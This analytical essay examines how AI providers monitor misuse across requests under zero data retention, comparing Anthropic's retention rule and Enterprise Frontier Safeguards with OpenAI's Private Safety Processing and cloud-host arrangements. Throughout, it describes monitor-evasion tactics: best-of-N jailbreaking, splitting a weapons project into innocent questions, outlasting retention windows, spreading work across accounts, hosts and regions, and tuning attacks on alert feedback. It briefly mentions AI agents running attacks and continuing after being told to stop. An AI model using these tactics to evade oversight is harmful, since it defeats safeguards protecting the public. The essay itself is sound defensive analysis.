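This calculation treats every attempt as independent and equally likely to succeed. Real attackers learn from their failures, and some classifiers will block a question however the attacker words it, so the true figures could be higher or lower. The count doesn't require any text, only a record such as "account 4417, biology, blocked". Anthropic keeps such results under ZDR, and OpenAI apparently does too.

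This weakens one argument for storing everybody's data. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, as an attack that is visible only across multiple requests. The provider does have to compare requests to see it, but can often do so using the classifier results alone. It needs stored text if the classifier doesn't flag the failed attempts. For instance, a classifier that reads only answers will find nothing wrong when the model refuses 299 times, and might then miss the one harmful answer. A provider could close most of this gap by also recording the model's refusals.

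Closing accounts after ten blocks would be too crude for large customers. A security firm that sends 20,000 requests a day and has 0.1% of them wrongly blocked would reach the limit within about half a day. The share of requests that the classifier blocks is a better signal, at 0.1% for the firm and 99.5% for the attacker. To match the firm's share, the attacker would have to hide 300 attempts among nearly 300,000 harmless requests, which would be expensive.

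The attacker can also use 30 accounts and make ten attempts on each, which brings the chance of success back up to 78%. Opening 30 ZDR accounts would be difficult because each needs approval, but opening 30 accounts in a ZDR customer's app might take only an hour. In that case the provider has to count blocks for the whole app as well as for each user, and ask the customer to investigate when the total rises.

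If a provider closes an account after its 250th blocked request, the model may already have answered one or two others. Without the text, the provider can't tell from the count whether those answers were dangerous.

### Forty innocent questions

Now suppose the attacker splits the project into 40 questions that a student might ask and puts each one in a new conversation. The questions look innocent, so the classifier flags them at the same 0.1% rate as innocent requests, and the chance of even one flag is about 4%. Any other customer who sends 40 ordinary questions has the same chance of being flagged, so even a careful count of flags can't show who is building a weapon.

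The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports OpenAI's example of the same problem, in which several conversations each look like ordinary research, but someone reading them together might recognise an attempted cyberattack.

If the provider keeps the classifier's scores as well as its verdicts, they may help a little. For example, ordinary requests might average 0.05 and an attacker's questions 0.15, when the classifier blocks at 0.8. If individual scores typically vary by 0.1, one score of 0.15 doesn't identify an attacker, but the average of 40 scores varies by only about 0.016, so the attacker's average stands out. A vaccine laboratory's average would stand out in the same way. The provider can use the scores to see which customers work on dangerous subjects, which it may already know from vetting them, but somebody has to read the questions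 to find the customer with bad intentions.

How much a provider loses under ZDR depends on how well it was using its logs, and Anthropic had de-emphasised offline monitoring by February 2026. If a provider seldom finds split projects among its ordinary customers, ZDR makes less difference than the argument above suggests, and the provider has a monitoring problem across all of its traffic.

Treating flag counting and text review as two safeguards, each with its own coverage figure, would be clearest. If the invented company with five routes keeps classifier results for its ZDR customers, flag counting covers 99.9% of requests, while review of stored text still covers 89.9%.

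## Required retention and customer-held logs

The simplest way for a provider to recover what it loses under ZDR is to stop offering it. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering ZDR for its "Covered Models", which it considers enough of a step up in capability to need extra safeguards. The first two were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic has since added the 5.1 and 5.2 versions of both. Anthropic stores prompts and answers for at least 30 days, then deletes them automatically unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them.

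The rule did not affect consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored, but only organisations with ZDR. They could keep ZDR for older models, but not in any workspace, Claude Enterprise organisation or cloud subscription with access to a Covered Model. A company that wanted both ZDR and a Covered Model had to use them in separate workspaces, organisations or subscriptions.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers can't change.

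Anthropic argues that some serious misuse shows up only across many requests, that finding it requires keeping the text for a while, and that the rule therefore has to apply everywhere the model is sold.

### Misuse that shows only across requests

OpenAI opposes mandatory retention but agrees with this premise. Its examples are people who repeatedly probe safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research, and agents that continue after someone tells them to stop.

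The examples vary in strength. Anthropic cites attackers who send hundreds of variations of one prompt, but a provider can often catch them by counting blocked requests. Anthropic's September threat report shows that real attackers spread their work out. In an operation against roughly 50 organisations, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. However, an agent that uses stolen credentials may well do something in a single session that a classifier could flag.

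Stolen customer keys are a better example, because each of the thief's requests may look ordinary and stand out only when compared with the customer's usual requests.

Neither company's announcement estimates how much misuse a cross-request monitor finds that real-time classifiers miss. Anthropic could now work this out from its own records by counting how many of the accounts it closed because of cross-request monitoring had no requests flagged by a real-time classifier. It's believable that cross-request monitors find misuse the classifiers miss, but until someone publishes such a number, it's hard to say how much safety depends on them.

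### Keeping the text for a while

A system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some data, according to Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report. Counts and scores are sometimes enough. But to recognise a weapons project split into 40 innocent-looking questions, a monitor needs the questions themselves, or summaries so detailed that customers would probably object to those too.

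It is less clear how long the logs need to be kept. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argues for "a meaningful period of time" and doesn't claim that 30 days is the right number. Suppose a monitor has to see 10 of a project's 40 questions together to recognise it. An attacker who spaces the questions evenly will escape detection if the project lasts more than four times as long as the storage period, because fewer than 10 questions will be stored at once.

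| Text kept for | Attacker has to spread the project over more than |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 28 days |
| 30 days | 120 days |
| 90 days | 360 days |

Retention slows a careful attacker but doesn't stop them. Storing text for a month seems reasonable against an attacker in a hurry. The monitor could do better by keeping a short note about suspicious accounts after it deletes the text.

None of this shows that Anthropic has to hold the text, which is what most customers objected to. When a regulated company adds another firm that stores its data, it has to notify its own customers and change contracts. Many customers must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. They told Anthropic that any person reviewing a flag had to be one of their own staff.

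Whatever the provider intends, someone can also steal stored text, or a court can demand it. In the *New York Times* copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said ZDR customers were unaffected because it never had their data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, which recounts the case, also reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified reasoning tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private test questions. The retention rule therefore left the public with less independent evidence about the model.

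### Applying the rule on every platform

If one platform still offered zero data retention (ZDR), attackers who knew about it would have a reason to use that platform. That is why Anthropic's retention policy also applies when the model runs on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, though each implements it differently.

Customers had to get approval for zero data retention, so an anonymous attacker would have found an ordinary account much easier to open. But that approval doesn't cover a thief who has the customer's API key or the strangers who use its app.

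The argument also applies to other companies' models, which Anthropic doesn't control. Anthropic's August Risk Report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, said the company expected the rule to hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". OpenAI did not follow. Still, a customer that leaves Anthropic for a rival's ZDR contract had ZDR before the rule, so cross-request monitoring of its traffic is no worse than it was then. The move reduces safety only if the rival's other safeguards are weaker.

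Even within Anthropic, stored text may cover only part of a project, because a customer can use Fable 5 for the hardest steps and an older Claude model, in a separate ZDR workspace, for the rest. This is probably acceptable if the hard steps are the ones that would reveal misuse.

There is a good case for keeping text somewhere and a reasonable one for applying the rule on all platforms. The case for having the model's developer hold the text is much weaker, and Anthropic stopped insisting on it within three months.

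### From June to November 2026

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), its alternative to mandatory retention, on 19 August, five days after Anthropic published its Risk Report. A day later, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was planning to soften its own retention rule. According to The Next Web, *The Wall Street Journal* saw OpenAI's preview as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers. OpenAI had a commercial reason to reject mandatory retention. Anthropic's concern about misuse is more credible because it was arguing against its own commercial interest.

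On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts. It developed the design with more than 100 customers. Eight of them belonged to the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ZDR. Anthropic later extended this option to 5.2.

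OpenAI began rolling out PSP to API customers in phases on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyers' guide from the consultancy Convective. Abdullahi's *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* reports that EFS opened as a public beta for eligible customers on 23 November, after Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe had tried it privately. EFS did not yet work on Microsoft Foundry.

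### How the two systems work

With EFS, a customer sets up storage in its own Amazon or Google cloud account, encrypts it with its own keys and decides who can read it. The customer's prompts and the model's answers are stored there, and the provider deletes its temporary copies. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials.

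When the software finds a pattern, it creates a report for the customer's security team called a Safety Case (unrelated to the structured arguments also called safety cases). The report lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but not their text. The team looks up the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company operates the system and the data stays in its environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

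In September Anthropic said these flags go directly to customers. Jon Turow, who leads its safeguards for frontier models, told Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company also gets an alert, without the related text. That alert matters because without it Anthropic might never learn that a dishonest customer had set off the monitor.

PSP stores less because it saves an interaction only if a classifier refers it or a sampling policy selects it, according to Convective's summary of OpenAI's implementation guide. It encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's Amazon or Microsoft storage for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of the records but no copies. OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI an alert with a category and a severity. The customer receives the full alert,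 and OpenAI decides whether to take action.

The table compares these systems with Anthropic's original rule.

| | Anthropic's June rule | EFS | PSP with ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text stored | All prompts and answers, 30 days | All prompts and answers, 30 days | Referred or sampled interactions, 30 days |
| Where it sits | With Anthropic or the cloud company | Customer's cloud storage | Customer's cloud storage |
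| Who holds the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | Customer | Customer can add a key, without which OpenAI can't decrypt |
| Who runs the analysis | Anthropic's automated systems | Anthropic's software, operated by the cloud company on Bedrock and Google | OpenAI's automated systems |
| What the developer learns | The flag and, if a reviewer opens it, the text | An alert and metadata | Category and severity |
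| Who reviews the text | Approved Anthropic staff | Customer's security team | Customer, which may share it with OpenAI |
| Who acts on a flag | Anthropic | Customer; Anthropic's part is unclear | OpenAI |

In all three cases, software has to decrypt the text to analyse it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* warns that a promise that employees can't see data is different from a promise that the company's systems can't.

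OpenAI's system also depends on retention, although the company presents the system as a way to avoid the kind of retention Anthropic required. The two companies now disagree more about how much text to keep and who should act on an alert than about whether to keep text at all.

If PSP's classifier refers every question about viruses, PSP will save all 40 of the innocent-looking questions, along with a lot of ordinary research. If it refers only questions that look dangerous, it may refer none of the 40, so any that are saved will come from the random sample. A random 10% sample of requests has about a 0.5% chance of including at least 10 of the 40. EFS would save all 40. But PSP leaves customers with fewer sensitive records to protect, and OpenAI could sample more heavily from accounts that already look suspicious.

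OpenAI's design is clearer about enforcement, but it is hard to act on an alert without seeing the text behind it. Suppose OpenAI receives eleven severe cybersecurity alerts in a month, ten caused by honest security teams and one by an attacker. Cutting off all eleven customers would punish ten innocent ones, and waiting for explanations would give the attacker more time.

The best approach may be to restrict all eleven and ask each for evidence. The honest teams can hand over their records if their own confidentiality rules allow it. The attacker has to hand over incriminating records or forge others. OpenAI could detect a forgery if its index included a digital fingerprint of every record.

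### When the customer is the attacker

Sending flags to the customer works well when the culprit is an employee or someone using a stolen key. The customer knows who is supposed to be testing which system, can call the person the key was issued to, and has a strong incentive to stop the misuse.

The same process fails if the customer is dishonest. It would learn from a Safety Case that the monitor had flagged something, and which transcripts triggered it. It could then try splitting up the project in different ways until no more cases appeared. Anthropic would see a series of alerts from one customer and could treat their number as evidence, as a provider can with blocked requests. But its announcement doesn't specify whether alerts alone are enough to suspend a customer.

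A major bank is unlikely to be a front for a weapons programme, so this risk is small while only large, well-known organisations use the system. The risk will grow if Anthropic offers EFS to thousands of smaller firms. Eligibility checks are therefore part of the safeguard, and a company should describe them when it makes claims about the monitoring.

An honest customer may also have reasons not to report an incident. Reporting that its agent broke into someone else's network could expose it to a lawsuit. A deadline would help. For example, Anthropic could restrict access for a customer that leaves a serious case unanswered for five days.

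Companies that build apps on the model are harder to deal with, because both they and Anthropic may not know who the users are. Anthropic is working to support these apps. Flags would presumably go to the app's maker, which may have promised its customers that nobody would read their conversations.

### Patterns across several customers

Anthropic argued for retention partly because sophisticated misuse can be spread over several sessions and accounts. If all the accounts belong to one bank, software that scans the bank's storage can connect them. But if an attacker splits 40 questions evenly among four companies' apps, the text is stored in four separate places under four sets of keys. A monitor that checks each store separately and needs to see 12 questions together to detect the misuse will miss it in all four.

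Under the June rule, Anthropic could in principle compare text from different customers on its own platform, but its EFS announcement doesn't describe a way to do this. OpenAI says PSP is meant to catch coordination across accounts, among other things, but doesn't specify whether it can link accounts that belong to different customers.

The developer can still compare customers' alerts, and four similar ones in one week might be worth investigating. But each customer's monitor covers only a quarter of the project, so the monitors may not raise any alerts.

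Each monitor could also send the developer a fingerprint of certain details, such as the network address of a machine under attack. Matching fingerprints from different customers would reveal a common target without revealing the conversations. This could help detect cyberattacks, but it wouldn't help with questions about growing a virus, because an attacker can word those differently each time. Some customers would also object that a fingerprint reveals more than the category and severity they agreed to share.

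### Logs that go missing

A customer that owns the storage can delete the records in it. According to Convective, OpenAI's guide bars customers from setting rules that delete PSP records before 30 days. The rules for EFS customers are less clear. The Stack reported in September that the data stayed under customers' own retention policies, while Metz reported in November that customers still had to keep it for 30 days. Someone evaluating EFS should ask for the contract terms, because a customer that could delete everything after a day would leave the monitor with very little to compare.

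A monitor could lose access to a log that nobody has deleted if a customer withdraws the encryption key or an administrator makes a mistake in the storage settings. If the monitor reports only the misuse it finds, the customer will then appear to have none.

The provider should compare the number of records the monitor expected with the number it could read. OpenAI's index should make this easy. For EFS, Anthropic or the cloud company would need a count of requests from its own servers, since a count taken from the customer's storage would leave out any records missing from the log.

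If records are missing, it would be safest for the provider to refuse all further requests, but an expired key could then cut off a hospital in the middle of the day. Warning the customer and cutting off access a few hours later seems better. Storage locks that prevent anyone from deleting a file before a set date would also help, especially against a dishonest employee with access to the logs.

A provider that keeps serving requests without readable logs should count them as uncovered by cross-request monitoring.

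### Checking the systems from outside

An outsider would want to check that nobody at the developer can read the text, and that the monitor runs and catches misuse. Public discussion has mostly been about the privacy claim. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* noted, soon after the announcements, that neither company had published an independent audit or its specific criteria for deciding what was unsafe. OpenAI has since produced a technical white paper on PSP, which helps readers judge the design, but they still need evidence that the system in use matches it.

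Remote attestation could provide some of this evidence. A computer's hardware produces a signed statement of which program is running, and an outsider compares it with the program that auditors have approved. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, proposes attestation among other tools for making such guarantees auditable. If the approved monitor can send out only a category and a severity, attestation is good evidence that the running program isn't sending prompts.

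Attestation is much weaker evidence of safety, because it can show that a particular monitor is running but not that the monitor recognises a cyberattack spread over three weeks. To find that out, someone has to send the monitor a realistic attack of that kind. Frequent updates are also a problem, and Tetali lists software updates among the open challenges. If the company changes the monitor every week to keep up with attackers, auditors have to approve a new version every week or let the company run versions they haven't seen.

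OpenAI is also testing Private Inference, which is meant to keep customers' text hidden from the company even while the model processes it. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the text stays encrypted inside isolated hardware whose security outsiders can check. The test started in November with a small group of customers. Any real-time classifier on this route would also have to run inside the isolated hardware, and OpenAI would need attestation to show that the classifier was running. Measuring safeguard coverage may therefore come to require privacy tools.

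### What each arrangement covers

Patterns within one customer and patterns across customers need separate coverage figures. In the invented company with five routes, ZDR customers send 10% of the traffic, and the company can review stored text from another 89.9%. The table shows coverage under four arrangements for the ZDR customers, assuming the system saves 20% of their requests in the last one.

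| Arrangement for ZDR customers | Monitoring within one customer | Monitoring across customers |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps all text for 30 days | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Temporary ZDR | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| Customers keep all text, and the monitor can read it | 99.9% | 89.9% |
| Customers keep selected records | 91.9% | 89.9% |

Coverage in the first row would still be 99.9% if every ZDR customer left because of mandatory retention, since their traffic would no longer count toward the total. A company that introduces the requirement should therefore report how much traffic it lost as well as its new coverage.

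The third row counts a request as covered only if someone who receives the flag is able and willing to act on it. Its figure is fair for stolen keys and dishonest employees. If the customer is dishonest, those requests count as covered only if the developer will act on an alert without seeing the text. EFS might therefore support the claim that software checks all of a customer's traffic for patterns and warns the customer's security team, but it doesn't yet support the claim that Anthropic will stop a customer that ignores the warning.

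PSP reviews only the interactions it saves, so it supports a narrower claim about stored text. The claim is stronger for those interactions because OpenAI can act on the results itself. Calculating PSP's coverage would require the share of requests that OpenAI refers or samples.

For the temporary ZDR period, a safeguard claim can cover only real-time classifiers and account enforcement. For customers who became eligible for the exception, the June rule was in force for 12 weeks, until 1 September, and was then suspended for nearly 12 more weeks before the EFS beta opened. Anthropic had said in its August report that retention was "essential" to detect sophisticated attacks that span several requests.

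Anthropic reduced the risk by limiting the exception to customers' internal business applications and reserving the right to withdraw it after misuse. The limit keeps out strangers who use a customer's public app, but it doesn't address stolen keys, one of Anthropic's main reasons for monitoring. Anthropic seems to have accepted this gap because customers needed a workable alternative. That may have been reasonable, but a coverage figure for those months should count traffic under the exception as having no monitoring across requests.

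In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI wrote that its monitoring of these models now extends to "most internal and external deployment settings" and, inside OpenAI, to every deployment where a model can use tools. That description is also hard to turn into a coverage figure, because the reader would need to know which settings are missing, how much traffic they carry and whether a ZDR customer with only request-by-request checks counts as monitored.

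## Cloud platforms and resellers

When a cloud company hosts another company's model, the two have to divide the work of scoring traffic with classifiers, reading what gets flagged and closing accounts. If neither does one of these jobs, that safeguard covers no one on the platform.

### Who does what

Developers whose models run on Amazon Bedrock can't see its logs or customers' prompts, according to an answer in the thread *Amazon Bedrock* on the community forum of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. This is because Amazon copies each developer's software into deployment accounts that Amazon owns and the developer can't access. It has one such account for each developer in each Region, its term for a group of data centres in one area.

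Two sets of classifiers may screen a request on a cloud platform, one of them the developer's. When Claude Fable 5 came to Bedrock, AWS told customers that the less capable Opus 4.8 would answer harmful prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or health. Presumably Amazon installs the classifiers that reroute these prompts along with the rest of Anthropic's software. If so, an improved classifier takes effect on Bedrock only after Amazon installs it, which might explain why Anthropic's August update to its biology classifier reached Anthropic's own platform first.

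The other set of classifiers is Amazon's. In AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, as it stood on 3 June 2026, Amazon said it might run classifiers on the traffic of any hosted model, including fine-tuned copies. They label the type of harm and a level of confidence, and Amazon looks for recurring behaviour in the results. Because Amazon said only that it might run them, a developer shouldn't rely on these classifiers in a safety claim until Amazon tells it how much traffic they cover.

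The table shows the arrangements for Anthropic's Covered Models, the strong models whose traffic every platform must retain by default. Claude Platform on AWS, which is separate from Bedrock, gives Amazon's customers access to Anthropic's own platform.

| | Amazon Bedrock | Claude Platform on AWS | Google's Agent Platform | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the classifiers | Anthropic's software on Amazon's servers, apparently; Amazon may add its own | Anthropic, apparently | Not specified | Not specified |
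| Who stores the text | Amazon | Anthropic | Google | Not specified |
| Who may read flagged text | Amazon staff | Approved Anthropic staff | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who can suspend a customer | Amazon | Anthropic, apparently | Not specified | Not specified |
| Where the customer allows storage | Account in each Region, or a single project | Workspace | Google cloud environment | Azure subscription |

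The Google and Microsoft entries come from Anthropic, which refers customers to Google for details of Google's settings. For Foundry, Anthropic says only that a customer with zero data retention (ZDR) needs a separate subscription to use these models. An auditor would have to find out who receives a flag, and whether that person can act on it, before counting traffic on either platform as monitored.

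The two Amazon products differ in who stores the text and who reads it, but a customer could reasonably call both "Claude on AWS". An inventory that recorded only the host's name would list them as one product.

### What Amazon keeps

Bedrock's storage rules depend on the model. Amazon keeps all prompts and answers from Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* in the November edition for its European Sovereign Cloud. For OpenAI's proprietary models, it keeps only traffic that a classifier has flagged, also for up to 30 days. Amazon's main documentation also applies the Fable rule to the newer Fable 5.2, according to AWS's *Data retention* as of 23 November. Amazon keeps nothing from older Claude models that permit zero retention, such as Opus 4.8.

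Suppose again that an attacker splits a project into forty innocent-looking questions about growing a virus. If the attacker uses Fable 5 on Bedrock, Amazon has all forty questions to compare. With one of OpenAI's models, Amazon has only the questions that a classifier flagged, which may be none. If the classifier flags 1% of requests, monitoring of stored text covers only that 1% of the OpenAI traffic on Bedrock.

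Amazon's staff may read Fable traffic that a classifier has flagged, but the main documentation allows Amazon to review any request to these models. A law firm deciding whether to send privileged documents would want to know which version applies.

Amazon enforces the storage rule by rejecting a request if the customer's chosen retention mode is below the model's minimum. A customer who has forbidden storage gets an error from Fable 5. This is a good design for coverage because a wrong setting blocks the request instead of letting unmonitored traffic through. The exceptions are accounts approved for ZDR on a particular model.

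The rule works less well when another model takes over. In June, AWS explained that if Fable 5's classifiers decline a request and Opus 4.8 answers it, Opus 4.8's storage rules apply to the answer. Amazon would then have the declined request, as part of Fable 5's traffic, but not the answer. Anthropic considers Opus 4.8 safe enough to offer without required retention, so the answer may not be dangerous. But a reviewer would want to see what the person did after the refusal, and in this case the record ends at the refusal.

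One customer's text can also be stored in several Regions, because Bedrock can process a request in a different Region from the one that received it, and Amazon stores the text where it processes the request. Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, found in *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) that the US version of the service used three Regions. If requests were spread evenly, each Region's log would hold 13 or 14 of the forty questions. Amazon doesn't specify whether its monitor checks these logs together. If it checks them separately, Amazon's routing would split up the project without the attacker having to do so.

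AWS lets customers who qualify for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) use a temporary ZDR option on Bedrock until 31 December 2026. After that, Amazon plans to keep their traffic for up to 30 days too.

In October, AWS sent these customers to their Anthropic representative for approval, but by late November it was sending them to its own account team. Both companies should keep the list of approved accounts, since either might otherwise count those accounts' traffic as monitored.

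### The data that was going to leave

Amazon's announcement on 9 June described a different arrangement, in which customers' data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary" once they opted into retention for Fable 5. Customers could use the model only in a mode that let Amazon share their prompts and answers with Anthropic. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded that Amazon's service terms of the same date required customers to consent to the transfer. The developer's blog post from that month was therefore right about the rule.

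According to Anthropic's help page, however, the retained Bedrock data was inside AWS. The security research firm Securosis pointed out the conflict in *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* and suggested that both statements could be true if the text stayed in Amazon's storage while Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there. For a customer's lawyers, a new company would still have access to the text, and contracts might need to change whichever country the data was stored in.

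The arrangement changed on 1 September, when Amazon released Fable 5.1 with a mode called "aws_review", in which Amazon stores the text, its own staff review it and Anthropic doesn't receive it. The same day, Amazon removed the clause about transfers to Anthropic from its service terms. ConductAtlas had found that clause in the 20 August version. Mitchell (2026), in *AWS adds Claude Fable 5.1 to Bedrock & AWS platform*, still described "aws_review" as new a week after its release. Amazon now treats the old sharing mode as a legacy setting that doesn't cause sharing.

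Amazon gave no reason in the terms or the announcement, but customer pressure is the most likely one. Many regulated companies had chosen Bedrock because model developers couldn't see their data there. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* quoted a German practitioner who called the June rule a deal breaker. Anthropic announced EFS on the same day Amazon changed its terms, so the companies probably negotiated the two changes together.

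It is still unclear whether Anthropic received any customer's text from Bedrock over the summer. Amazon writes that it does not share content with developers "today", which leaves open whether it did in July. This matters for coverage as well as privacy, because if Amazon wasn't sending the text and Anthropic wasn't reading it in Amazon's storage, then either Amazon was searching it for patterns or nobody was. A safety claim about Fable 5 that covers those months should include which company monitored Bedrock.

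### What the developer can still see

Anthropic now has much less information about misuse on Bedrock than on its own platform. Under the June rules, Amazon could share classifier metrics with developers, though the November European edition omits this. For customers on EFS, Anthropic gets an alert without the text. It can also send test prompts to Bedrock and see what the classifiers block, but it can't open a flagged conversation. This is probably why its program for approved security professionals couldn't offer Bedrock customers the usual human review in October.

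The developer would most need access to customers' text after a safeguard fails. If a classifier failed on Bedrock for as long as on the contractor platforms, Amazon would have to search for misuse, and it would have only the last 30 days of text. Anthropic would depend on the same search if it discovered a new kind of attack on its own platform and wanted to know whether anyone had tried it on Bedrock. The two companies should agree in advance on how Anthropic can request a search and what it gets back, so that they don't have to negotiate over customers' data during an emergency.

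An attacker can also split a project among several hosts, much as they can split it among several customers' apps. Under the June rule for Bedrock, Anthropic could in principle have compared text from Bedrock with text from its own platform. Under the current rule, it could do so only after each host had raised a flag.

If Amazon suspects a customer of a violation, it emails the address on the account to ask for information. It may suspend the customer's access to one model, or to all of Bedrock, if the customer breaks the terms or doesn't reply. This is a sensible way to treat a bank whose employee has done something strange, but it gives a dishonest customer a warning and some time. Amazon mentions no deadline for the reply.

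Anthropic is known to have cut off Bedrock customers only once, and it cut off all of them. In June, according to Classmethod's summary of Anthropic's account, Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls. Anthropic then asked Amazon to revoke everyone's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after launch. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it said blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and service resumed on 1 July.

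Amazon's documentation doesn't describe a way for a model developer to have a single Bedrock customer suspended, though its contract with Anthropic may provide one. If the contract doesn't, Anthropic could receive repeated serious alerts about one customer and have to choose between asking Amazon for help and withdrawing the model from all Bedrock customers.

### The setting that customers' alarms missed

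The June launch also caused a problem for customers who wanted to keep their data inside AWS. Many companies use software that monitors CloudTrail, AWS's log of administrative actions, and alerts them when someone changes a sensitive setting. Bedrock has an older interface called Runtime and a newer one called Mantle. A single request through Mantle could switch the whole account to the mode that allowed sharing with Anthropic.

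Each CloudTrail entry has an event source, a label for the service it came from, and Mantle's label differs from those of the rest of Bedrock. An alarm that looked for the older labels would not go off when someone changed the setting through Mantle. Securosis also found that Amazon's list of Mantle events left out the account-wide change, so customers had to test whether it produced an entry. The same change made through Bedrock's older administrative interface produced an ordinary entry.

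Securosis described what could go wrong but reported no case of somebody sharing data by mistake. The weakness also mattered for stolen keys. An account that had never allowed sharing couldn't use Fable 5, so a thief who wanted the model would first have needed a key with enough permissions to change the setting. That change would have been a strong sign of theft, but the customer's alarm might have missed it.

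Amazon offers a rule that prevents everyone in an organisation from choosing any mode except zero retention. Securosis complained that Amazon hadn't published it when the models launched. *Automate Bedrock Zero Data Retention Across All Accounts in Your Organization*, a July article on AWS's forum, explains that the rule stops people from changing the mode but doesn't set one, and that new accounts don't start at zero retention. An administrator has to set each account first. To check the result, the article's program reads the administrative setting, Mantle's account setting and the setting of every project in Mantle. Each Region has its own settings, so each needs a separate check.

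InfoQ reported that Amazon later advised customers to give Fable 5 its own project, so that the rest of their work could stay at zero retention. Only Mantle has projects, and when Classmethod tried Fable 5 on 1 July, the day service resumed, Mantle returned "not found" errors in all five Regions Classmethod tested. The model did work through Runtime. At least for that customer, the recommended separation wasn't possible that day.

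A host should therefore list its two interfaces as separate routes, even when they lead to the same model on the same machines. The customers' alarms failed because someone had connected them to one interface before the other existed. A host's classifiers or abuse logs could fail in the same way, and finding out would require testing each interface.

### Thousands of users behind one key

Some customers build products for other people, such as a homework app that sends the questions of 50,000 pupils through one account.

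OpenAI's safety identifier is a string that an app attaches to each request to identify the end user. An app with 50,000 pupils, for example, might send the code "u-7731" with every question from one pupil. OpenAI can then count suspicious requests for each code and suspend that pupil without cutting off the other 49,999.

If an app maker doesn't send identifiers, OpenAI may suspend its whole organisation. The suspension is temporary, and OpenAI tells developers to contact support if they think it is a mistake and need access back before a seven-day period ends. Losing even two days in exam season would harm a homework app. Honest developers therefore have a good reason to send identifiers, though those who have never had trouble may not think of it until after their first suspension.

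An identifier shows only that the developer attached the same label to several requests, not who typed them. A user may have lent her account to a friend or had it stolen. If OpenAI blocks an identifier, the same person can register again with a new email address and get a new one. Someone who uses two apps will normally have an unrelated identifier in each, so OpenAI can't use them to link that person's activity across the apps.

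The developer may also be careless or dishonest. An app that sends one code for all its users has identifiers on 100% of its requests but gets no benefit from them. An app that creates a new code for every request will appear to have a huge number of users who each ask a single question. A provider can look for both patterns without reading any text, but it can't easily detect a dishonest developer who gives each real user three stable codes.

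Identifiers can help a dishonest reseller. If OpenAI blocks one buyer's identifier, the reseller can give that buyer another while the organisation's account stays open. The provider therefore also has to monitor the organisation's total activity.

A company could report the share of its traffic for which it can act against a single end user. Suppose that at the invented company with five routes, 60% of the requests from standard API customers and ZDR customers carry end-user identifiers. Everyone on the consumer app has their own account. Suppose also that requests through the cloud platform carry no identifiers, since Amazon's abuse-detection rules describe action only against the customer's account.

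60 + (25 × 0.6) + (10 × 0.6) = 81%

The real-time classifier covers 99.9% of the same traffic. The 81% is also an upper limit, because it is calculated as if each identifier belonged to one real person.

### Resellers and proxy accounts

Some companies sell access to a model without building much of a product around it. Authorised resellers do this under a contract, as Classmethod does with Anthropic. The provider can require them to check their customers, attach identifiers and answer questions about a flag within a day. A reseller may know its customers better than the provider would if they are local firms that it visits.

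Unofficial resellers have no such agreement. They may open many ordinary accounts, buy them from other people or use stolen keys, then sell access through their own address. Buyers might want a lower price, live in a country where the provider doesn't offer its service, or have lost their own accounts. Such a network of accounts is often called a proxy network, because the provider sees the reseller's accounts instead of the buyers.

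The provider's real-time classifiers cover resold traffic as fully as direct traffic, because each request arrives through an ordinary endpoint. But resale weakens the safeguards that depend on knowing the customer. Nobody has vetted the buyer, and a suspended buyer can continue through another account. Cross-request monitoring may process every request but fail to link those from the same buyer.

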